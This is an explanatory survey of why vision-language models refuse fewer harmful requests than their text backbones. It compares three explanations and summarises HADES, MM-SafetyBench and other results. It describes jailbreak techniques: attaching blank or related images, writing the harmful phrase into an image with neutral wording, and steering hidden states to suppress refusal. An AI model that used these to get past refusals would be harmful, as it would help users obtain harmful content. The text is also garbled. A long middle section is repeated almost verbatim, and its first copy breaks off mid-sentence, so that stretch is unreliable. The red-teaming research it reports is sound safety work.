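# Why adding vision weakens the safety of aligned language models: three explanations and their evidence

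## How vision is added to an aligned language model, and three explanations for the lost safety

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers usually build one by connecting a network that processes images to an existing large language model, called the backbone, that can already hold a conversation and has been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Adding vision often weakens the backbone's refusals. Many VLMs answer harmful requests accompanied by an image that they would refuse as text alone, and even a blank image can have this effect. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) attached a blank image to harmful text, and the open model LLaVA-1.5 answered about twice as many of the requests. Research groups, many of them in China, have offered three explanations: that visual training erodes refusal, that images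 shift the model's internal states away from those that text produces, and that refusal learned on text does not carry over to images. All three concern particular parts and training stages of a VLM, so this section describes the parts first.

### From pixels to hidden states

A typical VLM has an image encoder, a projector, and a language model, called the backbone. The encoder turns a picture into a list of vectors, and the projector, a small network, converts those vectors into a form the backbone can process. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 is a good example because most studies of lost refusals include it or a close relative. Its backbone is Vicuna, an open chat model.

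The software first scales the picture to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder comes from CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with captions. It cuts the picture into 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all, each 14 by 14 pixels. As Vo (2026) describes in the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, a patch-based encoder then flattens each patch into a string of numbers (588 here, for 196 pixels in three colours) and multiplies the string by a learned matrix to get a vector. It sends the sequence of vectors through transformer layers, where each vector takes in information from the others. LLaVA-1.5's encoder has 24 of these layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

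Out come 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Vicuna cannot use them yet, because its word vectors have 4,096 numbers. The projector closes that difference. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, write it as

$$f(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ stretches each vector from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, $\phi$ is a smooth nonlinear function called GELU, and $W_2$ mixes the 4,096 numbers once more. The results are the visual tokens. They take their places in the input sequence next to the word vectors of the user's prompt, and from there on the backbone applies the same operations to both.

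Each layer of the backbone computes a new vector, called the hidden state, for the token at each position in the sequence. The hidden state of the prompt's last token matters most for refusal because the model uses it to compute the first word of its reply, and a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

A visual token has the length the language model expects and, after training, roughly the right statistics, but it doesn't correspond to any word in the vocabulary. Even a blank image produces 576 visual tokens, as many as any photograph, while a one-sentence question produces perhaps twenty tokens.

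### The LLaVA recipe

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original LLaVA, which used an even simpler projector, the single matrix $W$ in $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ is the encoder's output and $H_v$ the visual tokens. Later that year, a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research replaced the matrix with the two-layer network and enlarged the data to produce LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). Training has two stages.

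In the first stage, the model trains on about 558,000 captioned pictures. Given a picture and a request for a short description, it learns to reproduce the caption. This stage cannot damage the refusals stored in the backbone, because the encoder and the backbone stay frozen and only the projector's weights change. The original paper describes the aim as "a compatible visual tokenizer for the frozen LLM".

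The projector learns a rather coarse translation from image vectors to word vectors. Gröger's team, at EPFL, the University of Basel and HSLU, found that 10 to 20% of the caption data already gives most of the benefit, though they used a smaller backbone for that experiment. They also averaged the weights of two projectors that had started from the same initial values but trained on different datasets, and the averaged projector worked at least as well as either. They then skipped projector training and computed a projector from the mean of the image vectors, the mean of the word vectors, and the spread of each set along its main directions. Across seven pairings of encoder and backbone, this matched the trained projector or came close. So projector training mainly moves image vectors into the same general region as word vectors, and nothing in it forces a picture of a knife to land where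 the word "knife" lands. The study's 16 benchmarks measure knowledge, reading and perception. They don't test whether coarse placement is also good enough for refusal, which matters for two of the three explanations.

Visual instruction tuning is the second stage. The model trains on about 665,000 examples of questions and instructions with answers, and the backbone's weights now change along with the projector's. The examples include conversations about pictures, short-answer questions, text to read out of images and some ordinary text chats. For the original LLaVA data, a text-only version of GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote the dialogues from captions and object coordinates, not from the pictures themselves. Training scores the model only on its answers. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, note that data of this kind contain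 few harmful inputs, so the model gets hundreds of thousands of examples of answering and hardly any occasion to refuse.

The two stages together took roughly 26 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. That is little enough computing for a university group to change something and retrain, which partly explains why so much of the evidence comes from this one family.

### Designs that leave the backbone alone, and designs that have none

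Some VLMs leave the backbone's weights unchanged. *BLIP-2* (2023) connects a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model through a trained module, the Q-Former, which reduces a picture to 32 vectors. MiniGPT-4 also keeps its backbone frozen. In Meta's Llama 3, described in Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues' *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the image encoder feeds the language model through added cross-attention layers, which let text positions draw information from the picture. The language model's own weights don't change, so its performance on text alone is guaranteed to stay the same. These designs are useful controls. If a VLM with an unchanged backbone still answers more harmful requests when a picture is present, as MiniGPT-4 did in the tests by Li and colleagues, changed backbone weights cannot be the reason.

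Natively multimodal models, which their developers describe as trained on images and text together, have no earlier text-only version to compare them with, so there is no clear way to measure how much adding vision weakened their refusals. The comparison is even harder for closed commercial systems. Li and colleagues treated GPT-4 as the backbone of GPT-4V and Gemini Pro as that of Gemini Pro Vision, but outsiders cannot check these pairings. Xu and colleagues left closed models out because they had no access to the checkpoints, training methods or data.

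### What refusal training does, and why it normally covers only text

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it gets, harmful or not. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. They collect examples of such requests and either train the model to imitate written refusals or let it produce answers and reward the ones that people (or another model) judge acceptable. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

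The result leaves a trace in the hidden states. Take the average hidden state over harmful prompts that the model refuses, subtract the average over harmless prompts that it answers, and the difference is a refusal direction:

$$d^{\ell} = \mu^{\ell}_{\text{refused}} - \mu^{\ell}_{\text{answered}},$$

with one such vector for each layer $\ell$. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, use this formula, which comes from earlier work on text models. Researchers can move a hidden state along the direction while the model runs, an operation called steering. Suppressing the direction removes refusals, and pushing far enough the other way produces them. The estimated point beyond which the model refuses is the refusal boundary.

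Almost all of this training uses text. D'Incà and colleagues explain that harmful image-and-text examples are much harder to collect than harmful sentences, so VLMs mostly inherit whatever safety the backbone has. Pictures also add many more cases to cover. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) point out that the harm may be in the picture, whatever the text says, or in a question about a harmless picture. Their training set, to their knowledge the first of its kind for VLMs, has about 3,000 examples, compared with 665,000 in the second stage of LLaVA-1.5's training.

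Backbones also differ in how strongly they refuse harmful requests before vision is added. Xu and colleagues rate the safety of Vicuna as weak, Mistral-7B as medium and Qwen-7B as strong. The most-studied VLM is built on Vicuna, the weakest of the three.

### The three explanations

The **erosion** explanation is that visual instruction tuning changes the weights that produced refusals, so the model refuses less, with or without an image. Li and colleagues propose that the more of the backbone's parameters the tuning changes, the more alignment the model loses. Zong and colleagues describe the tuning as making the backbone forget its safety training, and they test this by giving the same text, without an image, to the backbone and the tuned model. Qi and colleagues (2023) had already observed in text-only work that fine-tuning a language model on even a small amount of text may compromise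 its safety.

**Representation shift.** The refusal mechanism is still there, but an image moves the hidden states out of the region where it operates. In symbols, if $h(I,T)$ is the hidden state for text $T$ with image $I$, the shift is

$$\Delta h = h(I,T) - h(\varnothing,T),$$

the difference that the image makes while the text and the weights stay the same. An early statement of the idea came from the United States: Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, working at the University of California, Davis, and AWS AI Labs, argued that encoder and language model train separately, that their representations therefore cluster in different regions, and that the backbone's safety training covers only the region of text. (The measured distance between the two regions is the modality gap.) Chinese groups have since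 made the claim more specific. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, from Wuhan University with the University at Buffalo and Xi'an Jiaotong University, hold that the refusal boundary learned on text remains valid for image inputs, and that most harmful image inputs simply land on the wrong side of it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, from Tongji University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, single out one component of $\Delta h$: the part that points from the average refused harmful input towards the average answered one. On their account the hidden states still mark the request as harmful, and yet no refusal follows.

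**Failed transfer.** This explanation holds that refusal training taught the backbone to react to harmful words, and that connecting an encoder does not extend that reaction to harmful pictures. Its main proponents are Xu and colleagues, at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei. They claim that the VLM keeps its backbone's refusals on text but lacks comparable refusals when a picture carries the same content. On this view, adding vision does not remove any safety, because the model never had the ability to refuse harmful pictures.

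### What each explanation predicts

A blank image, a harmful image and no image at all make a fairly good set of probes, because the explanations disagree about them.

| Input to the VLM | Erosion | Representation shift | Failed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, no image | Fewer refusals than the backbone gives | About as many as the backbone gives | About as many as the backbone gives |
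| The same text with a blank image | No further loss | Fewer refusals, which return when the shift is undone | No further loss, since the text still states the harm |
| Harm visible only in the image | No worse than the same request in text | Fewer refusals, which return when the shift is undone | Few refusals |

The top row isolates erosion. If the tuned model refuses text requests as often as its backbone did, erosion explains little of the lost safety, however badly the model handles images. Many demonstrations of the problem rely on the bottom row, which cannot distinguish shift from failed transfer, whereas testing with a blank image can, at least in principle.

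In practice, the two explanations overlap. Xu and colleagues argue that refusal fails to transfer because a picture's hidden states do not line up with those of a text with the same meaning. Liu, Shang and colleagues, who start from the shift, write that safety abilities developed on text do not transfer to the shifted region. Both accounts could describe the same model, with the shift as the mechanism and the failed transfer as the outcome.

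What remains in dispute is what it takes to bring refusal back. Liu, Shang and colleagues estimate the shift with meaningless images, blank or noisy, and correct the hidden state by

$$h^{*} = h_{\text{image}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The term in brackets contains no information about what the actual picture shows. If adding it restores refusals, the displacement was the obstacle and the rest of the machinery works. Xu and colleagues add something different to the picture's hidden states: the average hidden state of a caption that describes the picture. That supplies the harmful content in words. A model that refuses only after this second kind of help may have had no usable reading of the picture to begin with, which is failed transfer in the strict sense.

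Two caveats apply to the table. First, the explanations do not exclude one another, and a model such as LLaVA-1.5, with a tuned backbone and a coarse projector, could have all three problems at once. Second, adding an image can also make a model refuse more often. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-VL-2B refused 85.6% of harmful requests given as text and between 88% and 99% when any image was attached, even a blank one. A representation shift can evidently push a model towards refusal too, so the representation-shift explanation needs to specify the direction of the shift as well as its size.

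### What correlation, intervention and retraining can establish

Much of the evidence for representation shift was correlational at first. Researchers record hidden states for inputs with and without images, plot them, find two separate clouds, and note that the model refuses less in one of them. This shows only that the states differ, which is expected because any image, even a holiday photograph, changes the hidden states. Wei and colleagues criticize earlier shift studies for not identifying which part of the shift causes the harmful answers. Comparisons between released models are also correlational. MiniGPT-4 and MiniGPT-v2 differ in how much of the backbone their training changed, but they also differ in other ways, any of which could explain a gap in refusals.

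An intervention on hidden states gives stronger evidence. The experimenter keeps the weights and prompt fixed, changes one vector inside the network, and observes the reply. If the model now refuses, changing that vector was enough to cause the refusal in that model. Zhang and colleagues rely on this kind of evidence. They shifted the hidden states of image inputs across the boundary estimated from text, and the model began to refuse.

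The steered model also refused harmless requests. In an extreme case, D'Incà and colleagues found that steering one layer of Google's Gemma 3 made it refuse 96.4% of safe inputs. Such steering shows that the refusal mechanism can activate on image inputs, but not whether it was inactive in ordinary use because of the shift or for some other reason that a strong enough push would override. A convincing intervention therefore removes only the shift that the image caused, leaves the model able to answer harmless requests, and works better than an equally large push in an arbitrary direction. Even then, no intervention on a finished model can show how training brought it to that state.

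Erosion is a claim about what training does, so the only direct way to test it is to retrain the model. Zong and colleagues, for instance, removed the examples that a safety classifier had flagged in LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and trained the model again, so that any change in its refusals could be traced to the data. However, one change to the data alters millions of weights, and the outcome does not show which of them mattered. Even if a few thousand refusal examples with pictures repair a VLM, that does not establish the cause, because they would probably work whether the original problem was erosion, shift or failed transfer.

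Comparing a VLM with its backbone on text alone can show a safety gap even when training has not changed the backbone. MiniGPT-4's backbone is frozen, so its text-only refusals should match the backbone's exactly. Yet the percentages that Li and colleagues report correspond to 1 harmful answer in 750 for the backbone and 21 in 750 for MiniGPT-4 without an image. Different wording around the prompt is a likely cause, though they do not say. A gap of two or three points in a text-only comparison is therefore weak evidence that tuning weakened the backbone's safety.

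### Test sets and scores

It matters for all of these comparisons whether harm is explicit, meaning that the text alone states it, or implicit, meaning that one needs the image to see it. Wei and colleagues object to implicit tests because someone has to rewrite the text first, replacing the name of a crime with a phrase like "this activity". A drop in refusals may then come from the vaguer wording. Abstract harms such as fraud are also hard to recognise from a picture at all. Six test sets recur in the literature:

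- AdvBench has about 500 harmful instructions in text only, all of them explicit.
- XSTest has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that merely look unsafe (how to shoot a photo), so it also catches models that refuse too much.
- MM-SafetyBench gives its requests in a text-only form and in a form with an image, which may be a generated picture, a picture of words, or both.
- HADES, from Li and colleagues, has 750 harmful instructions in five categories, each with a matching image; its attack versions move the harmful keyword out of the text and into the picture.
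- FigStep renders harmful instructions as writing inside an image.
- VLGuard, the dataset from Zong and colleagues, has a test set of 558 safe and 442 unsafe images, with both safe and unsafe instructions for the safe ones.

AdvBench and XSTest are suited to testing for erosion because they need no picture. The paired versions in MM-SafetyBench and the explicit instructions in HADES are suited to testing for shift.

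Scores come under several names. The refusal rate is the share of harmful inputs that the model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that it answers:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of responses scored as harmful}}{\text{number of harmful inputs}}.$$

The measured success of an attack depends on how replies are scored. Zong and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, and they check the result with Llama Guard, a classifier for unsafe text. Li and colleagues use a judge model trained on human ratings of harm. Xu and colleagues report a "defence success rate", the share of cases in which another judge model finds no harmful response. These methods can give different results for the same reply. A phrase list counts confused rambling as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase, while a judge model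 may well rate it harmless. A phrase list can also miss a successful attack if the reply opens with an apology and then complies. An attack success rate from one paper and a defence success rate from another therefore do not add up to 100%.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable, especially when the same prompt is tested with and without the image and the same judge scores both responses. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) uses such pairs to show that merely attaching an image changes how readily many VLMs refuse. Three judge models agreed on the direction and rough size of every effect in the study. Their agreement would not reveal an error that all such judges share, and the human checks that could reveal one covered only about 50 responses per condition.

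## Which safety is lost, and with which inputs

Researchers who report that a VLM has lost some of its backbone's safety may mean any of three losses, and papers often discuss them without distinguishing them. As an example, a safety-trained backbone will normally decline a fairly mild request, such as one for help with stealing a bicycle.

- **Plain-text loss.** A user types "Explain how to steal a bicycle" and attaches nothing. The backbone refused this sentence, but the VLM answers it.
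- **Added-image loss.** The VLM refuses the bare sentence but answers it when the user attaches an image. The image may be blank, or show a beach, or show a bicycle. The text states the harm in full every time.
- **Moved-harm loss.** The user types "Explain how to do what the picture shows", and the image supplies the rest, either as a scene (someone cutting through a lock) or as the written words "steal a bicycle". The VLM answers, although it refuses the same request in plain text.

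Researchers measure plain-text loss by comparing the VLM with its backbone. They measure added-image and moved-harm loss against the VLM's own behaviour on text, so they don't need to run the backbone for either.

### The same request with no image, a blank one and a related one

For their HADES comparison, Li and colleagues used 750 instructions that each state the harm in the text. They kept the wording of each instruction the same and attached nothing, a blank square, or a related photograph. To find the photograph, they searched Google for the instruction's harmful keyword and used CLIP to pick the best match among five results. The table gives attack success rates in percent, so higher means less safe.

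| Model | Backbone | VLM, no image | VLM, blank image | VLM, related image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.9 | 26.1 | 54.1 | 68.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, tuned with LoRA | 28.9 | 26.7 | 51.7 | 62.8 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.5 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4V | 1.1 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

(LoRA is a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone.)

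LLaVA-1.5 shows no plain-text loss, since it answers slightly fewer harmful requests than its backbone. But adding a blank image raises that rate by 28 points, and a related photograph raises it by another 14, so about two thirds of its added-image loss occurs without any picture content. For MiniGPT-4, the blank image adds 6 points and the related one 15 more. Adding an image barely changes GPT-4V's results, and it does marginally better with a blank image than with none. So even in early 2024, a VLM could take an image without becoming much less safe. Gemini Pro Vision gives no harmful answers to any of the 750 text prompts, which is odd and may be due to a filter in front of the model, though outsiders cannot check this.

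However, an unrelated image doesn't always have this effect on LLaVA-1.5. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on 300 harmful questions, each once with a related picture from Google and once with a random picture from LLaVA's own training data. Only the related pictures raised the attack success rate much. With random pictures, the rate was 5.1% for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech, close to what the paper reports for text alone on its full question set (5.3% and 3.8%).

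A blank square doubled the harmful answers in one test, while a random photograph had no effect in the other. The results may differ because the tests used different judges, prompts and images. How often the model answers harmful requests without an image probably matters as well. LLaVA-1.5 already answered 26% of the HADES instructions as plain text, which suggests that it was close to answering many of the others. Adding an image with even a small effect would lead it to answer many of these borderline requests, but few of those it refuses firmly.

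A third dataset, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 harmful questions with harmless photographs that aren't needed to answer them. In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested five open VLMs on it. Without the photographs, nearly all replies were harmless. With them, the share of harmless replies fell to about 20% for every model except Qwen-VL-Chat. The photographs are related to the questions; for example, a question about hurting people with skis comes with a photograph of a skier. This fits the finding of Liu and colleagues that an image weakens safety more when it matches the topic of the question.

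### Moving the harm into the image

MM-SafetyBench is also the main source of tests for moved-harm loss. GPT-4 writes a harmful question and picks out its key phrase. Software then turns the phrase into an image in three ways: a generated picture, the phrase in black text on white, or the picture with the phrase underneath. Finally, the question is reworded to refer to the image. "List steps to steal a bicycle" would become something like "The image shows a phrase of an activity. List steps to perform this activity."

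In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, nearly all of the increase in harmful answers came from writing the key phrase into the image. Averaged over the eight categories in which that phrase is itself harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 11% of text-only questions, 16% of questions with a generated picture, 55% with the written phrase, and 56% with both.

A low attack success rate with pictures can hide a low refusal rate, because a model may answer harmlessly when the picture fails to convey the harmful request. Gou's team give the example of a hacking question whose generated picture shows only a computer. LLaVA-1.5 answered with harmless tips for a computer project rather than refusing.

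Zhang and colleagues at Wuhan University counted refusals instead. They took 972 harmful questions from eight MM-SafetyBench categories, probably the eight with harmful key phrases, since those also total 972. They gave each model the questions both as text and with an image.

| Model | Refusals, text version (%) | Refusals, image version (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 |
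| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 |

LLaVA-1.5 refused about six of the 972 image versions. The commercial models started with much higher refusal rates and still lost 22 to 26 points, so the loss isn't limited to small academic systems. The sample prompts in the paper refer to a phrase at the bottom of the image, the wording MM-SafetyBench uses for a picture with the phrase written underneath. These drops in refusal occur when the harm moves into the image, so they don't show how adding an image affects refusal when the sentence stays the same.

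Refusals would also fall if the new wording hid the request too well, and Zhang's team made two checks for this. They first asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash whether the two versions of each prompt express the same intent. The judges said yes for 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs. I

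## Which safety is lost, and with which inputs

Researchers who report that a VLM has lost some of its backbone's safety may mean any of three losses, and papers often don't distinguish between them. A safety-trained backbone will normally decline a fairly mild request, such as one for help with stealing a bicycle.

- **Plain-text loss.** A user types "Explain how to steal a bicycle" and attaches nothing. The backbone refused this sentence, but the VLM answers it.
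- **Added-image loss.** The VLM refuses the bare sentence but answers it when the user attaches an image. The image may be blank, or show a beach, or show a bicycle. The text states the harm in full every time.
- **Moved-harm loss.** The user types "Explain how to do what the picture shows", and the image supplies the rest, either as a scene (someone cutting through a lock) or as the written words "steal a bicycle". The VLM answers, although it refuses the same request in plain text.

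Only plain-text loss is measured by comparing the VLM with its backbone. The baseline for added-image and moved-harm loss is the VLM's own behaviour on text, so researchers can measure both without running the backbone.

### The same request with no image, a blank one and a related one

In their HADES comparison, Li and colleagues used 750 instructions that each state the harm in the text. They tested each instruction with no image, a blank square, and a related photograph, keeping the wording the same. To find the photograph, they searched Google for the instruction's harmful keyword and used CLIP to choose the best match among five results. The table gives attack success rates in percent, so higher means less safe.

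| Model | Backbone | VLM, no image | VLM, blank image | VLM, related image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.9 | 26.1 | 54.1 | 68.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, tuned with LoRA | 28.9 | 26.7 | 51.7 | 62.8 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.1 | 8.7 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.5 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4V | 1.1 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 |

(LoRA is a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone.)

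LLaVA-1.5 shows no plain-text loss here, since it answers slightly fewer harmful requests than its backbone, but its added-image loss is large. A blank image raises its rate of harmful answers by 28 points and a related photograph adds another 14, so about two thirds of the loss occurs without any picture content. The proportions differ for MiniGPT-4, where the blank image adds 6 points and the related one 15 more. GPT-4V's rate barely changes when an image is added, and was marginally lower with a blank image than with none. So even in early 2024, a VLM could take an image without becoming much less safe. Gemini Pro Vision's rate of zero across all 750 text prompts is odd, and may come from a filter in front of the model, which outsiders cannot check.

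But an unrelated image doesn't always have this effect on LLaVA-1.5. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave the model 300 harmful questions, each once with a related picture from Google and once with a random picture from LLaVA's own training data. Only the related pictures raised the attack success rate much. With random pictures, the rate was 5.1% for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech, about the same as they report for text alone on their full question set (5.3% and 3.8%).

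A blank square doubled the harmful answers in one test, while a random photograph had no effect in the other. The difference may come from the tests' different judges, prompts and images, but how often the model answers harmful requests without an image probably matters as well. LLaVA-1.5 already answered 26% of the HADES instructions as plain text, which suggests that it was close to answering many of the others. Even a small effect from an image would lead the model to answer many of these borderline requests, but few of those it firmly refuses.

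Another dataset, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 harmful questions with harmless photographs that aren't needed to answer them. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested five open VLMs on it in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. Nearly all replies were harmless without the photographs, but adding them reduced the share to about 20% for every model except Qwen-VL-Chat. The photographs are related to the questions. For example, a question about hurting people with skis comes with a photograph of a skier. This fits the finding of Liu and colleagues that an image weakens safety more when it matches the question's topic.

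### Moving the harm into the image

MM-SafetyBench is also the main source of tests for moved-harm loss. GPT-4 writes a harmful question and picks out its key phrase. The phrase then appears in an image as a generated picture, as text, or as both, and the reworded question refers to the image. For example, "List steps to steal a bicycle" would become something like "The image shows a phrase of an activity. List steps to perform this activity."

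Writing the key phrase into the image accounts for nearly all of the increase in harmful answers. Averaged over the eight categories in which the phrase itself is harmful, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to 11% of questions with text alone, 16% with a generated picture, 55% with an image of the written phrase, and 56% with an image containing both.

A model can have a low attack success rate with pictures and still rarely refuse, because a picture may fail to convey the harmful request. Gou and colleagues give the example of a hacking question whose generated picture shows only a computer. LLaVA-1.5 didn't refuse, but answered with harmless tips for a computer project.

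Zhang and colleagues at Wuhan University gave each model 972 harmful questions from eight MM-SafetyBench categories (the eight with harmful key phrases contain exactly 972), in both a text version and a version with an image, and counted refusals.

| Model | Refusals, text version (%) | Refusals, image version (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 |
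| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 |

LLaVA-1.5 refused about six of the 972 image versions. The commercial models still lost 22 to 26 points, so the loss is not limited to small academic systems. The sample prompts in the paper refer to a phrase at the bottom of the image, which is how MM-SafetyBench words its prompts when the phrase is written under a picture. The drops therefore measure moved-harm loss, in which the harmful phrase moves from the text into the image. They don't show the effect of adding an image to an unchanged sentence.

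Refusals would also fall if the new wording hid the request too well, so Zhang's team ran two checks for this. In the first, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash judged whether the two versions of each prompt express the same intent. They rated 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs as matching, respectively. This check is weaker than it looks, because the instructions to the judges mention only the text part of the image version, and text such as "list steps to perform this activity" does not identify the activity. Either the judges received more than the instructions describe, or they rated pairs as matching without enough information to tell.

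The other check is more convincing. GPT-5.4-mini compared the replies that were not refusals with the original text question. For LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, 70 to 80% of these replies fully addressed the harmful request and at most 16% were off topic, so these models had mostly interpreted the request correctly. The evidence is weaker for LLaVA-NeXT, because only 25% of its replies fully addressed the request and 69% partly addressed it, a category that includes related but incomplete material.

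The size of the drops is less certain than the two decimal places suggest. In a later comparison of defences, Zhang's team used 772 of the same 972 image prompts, and LLaVA-1.5 without a defence refused 196 of them (25.39%). This contradicts the earlier result, in which it refused only six of the full 972, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Qwen2.5-VL refused 36.53% in the later comparison, less than before, and Llama-3.2-Vision refused 61.25%, more than before. LLaVA-NeXT refused 29.15%. All four rates are still below the rates on text, but LLaVA-NeXT's is only barely below.

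### Ten recent models, eight image conditions

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, from SB Intuitions, mainly studies the neurons behind refusal, but one of its experiments covers both added-image and moved-harm loss. The team combined each of 472 harmful intents with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful picture, and the harmful request written as an image in three styles. They paired each condition with three text prompts: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal.

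The table shows refusal rates in percent. The first three columns of figures test for added-image loss, and the last two, compared with the no-image column, test for moved-harm loss.

| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, blank image | Harmful text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, request written in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
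| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
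| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

When the text states the harm, most of these models refuse regardless of the image. The average refusal rate across the ten models is 92.6% without an image, 92.5% with a blank one, and 95.0% with an ordinary photograph. The clearest exceptions are Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V, whose refusal rates fall by 14 and 11 points with a harmful picture. In about half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL switched from refusing to answering, it mentioned the image before it complied.

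With the neutral instruction, the ten models refused between 10.4% and 93.4% of the harmful pictures. Part of this spread may come from how well the models interpret pictures, because a model that mistakes a burglary for home repairs has no reason to refuse. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4%, but the same model in thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning first, refused only 50.8%. All ten models refused more often when the request was written in the image.

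Liu and colleagues got far more harmful answers out of LLaVA-1.5 with written phrases than with pictures. This doesn't conflict with the Tokyo team's results, because the Tokyo team counted refusals rather than harmful answers. A written request is easier to understand than a picture, and a model that understands it may either comply or refuse. LLaVA-1.5 mostly complied, while the newer models mostly refuse.

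The harmless questions help show whether models refuse because a picture is harmful. Qwen2.5-VL refused 18.6% of them with a harmful picture attached and 18.4% with an ordinary photograph. Gemma-4 refused slightly fewer with the harmful picture. The harm in the picture made much difference only in some models, such as Qwen3-VL-32B (8.8% against 24.8%).

### Whether the two studies conflict

The main results of the Wuhan and Tokyo studies seem to conflict mostly because the two teams measured different losses. The Wuhan team moved the harmful content from the text into the image, and refusals collapsed. The Tokyo team found that refusals held steady when an image was added but the text still stated the harm. When the Tokyo team also removed the harm from the text, refusals fell there too.

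Both teams tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so their results can be compared more closely. In the Wuhan team's test, the model's refusals fell by 32 points. In the Tokyo team's test, they fell by 29 points when harmful text alone was replaced by the neutral instruction with a harmful picture, but by only 12 when the image contained the request in writing. The Wuhan images also contained writing, so the 12-point drop is arguably the fairer comparison, and the difference between 12 and 32 points needs explaining.

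The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference. The Tokyo team started with 992 usable intents and kept only the 472 that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* names this as a limitation. The filter removed most of the requests that models only narrowly refuse, which are the ones an image could most easily get them to answer. The Wuhan set has no such filter, and even the most cautious model there refused only 83% of the text versions. The images also differ. The Tokyo images contained the entire request in writing, whereas an MM-SafetyBench image contains only the key phrase, which the model has to combine with the question. Running the ten models on the 520 discarded intents would show how much the filter matters.

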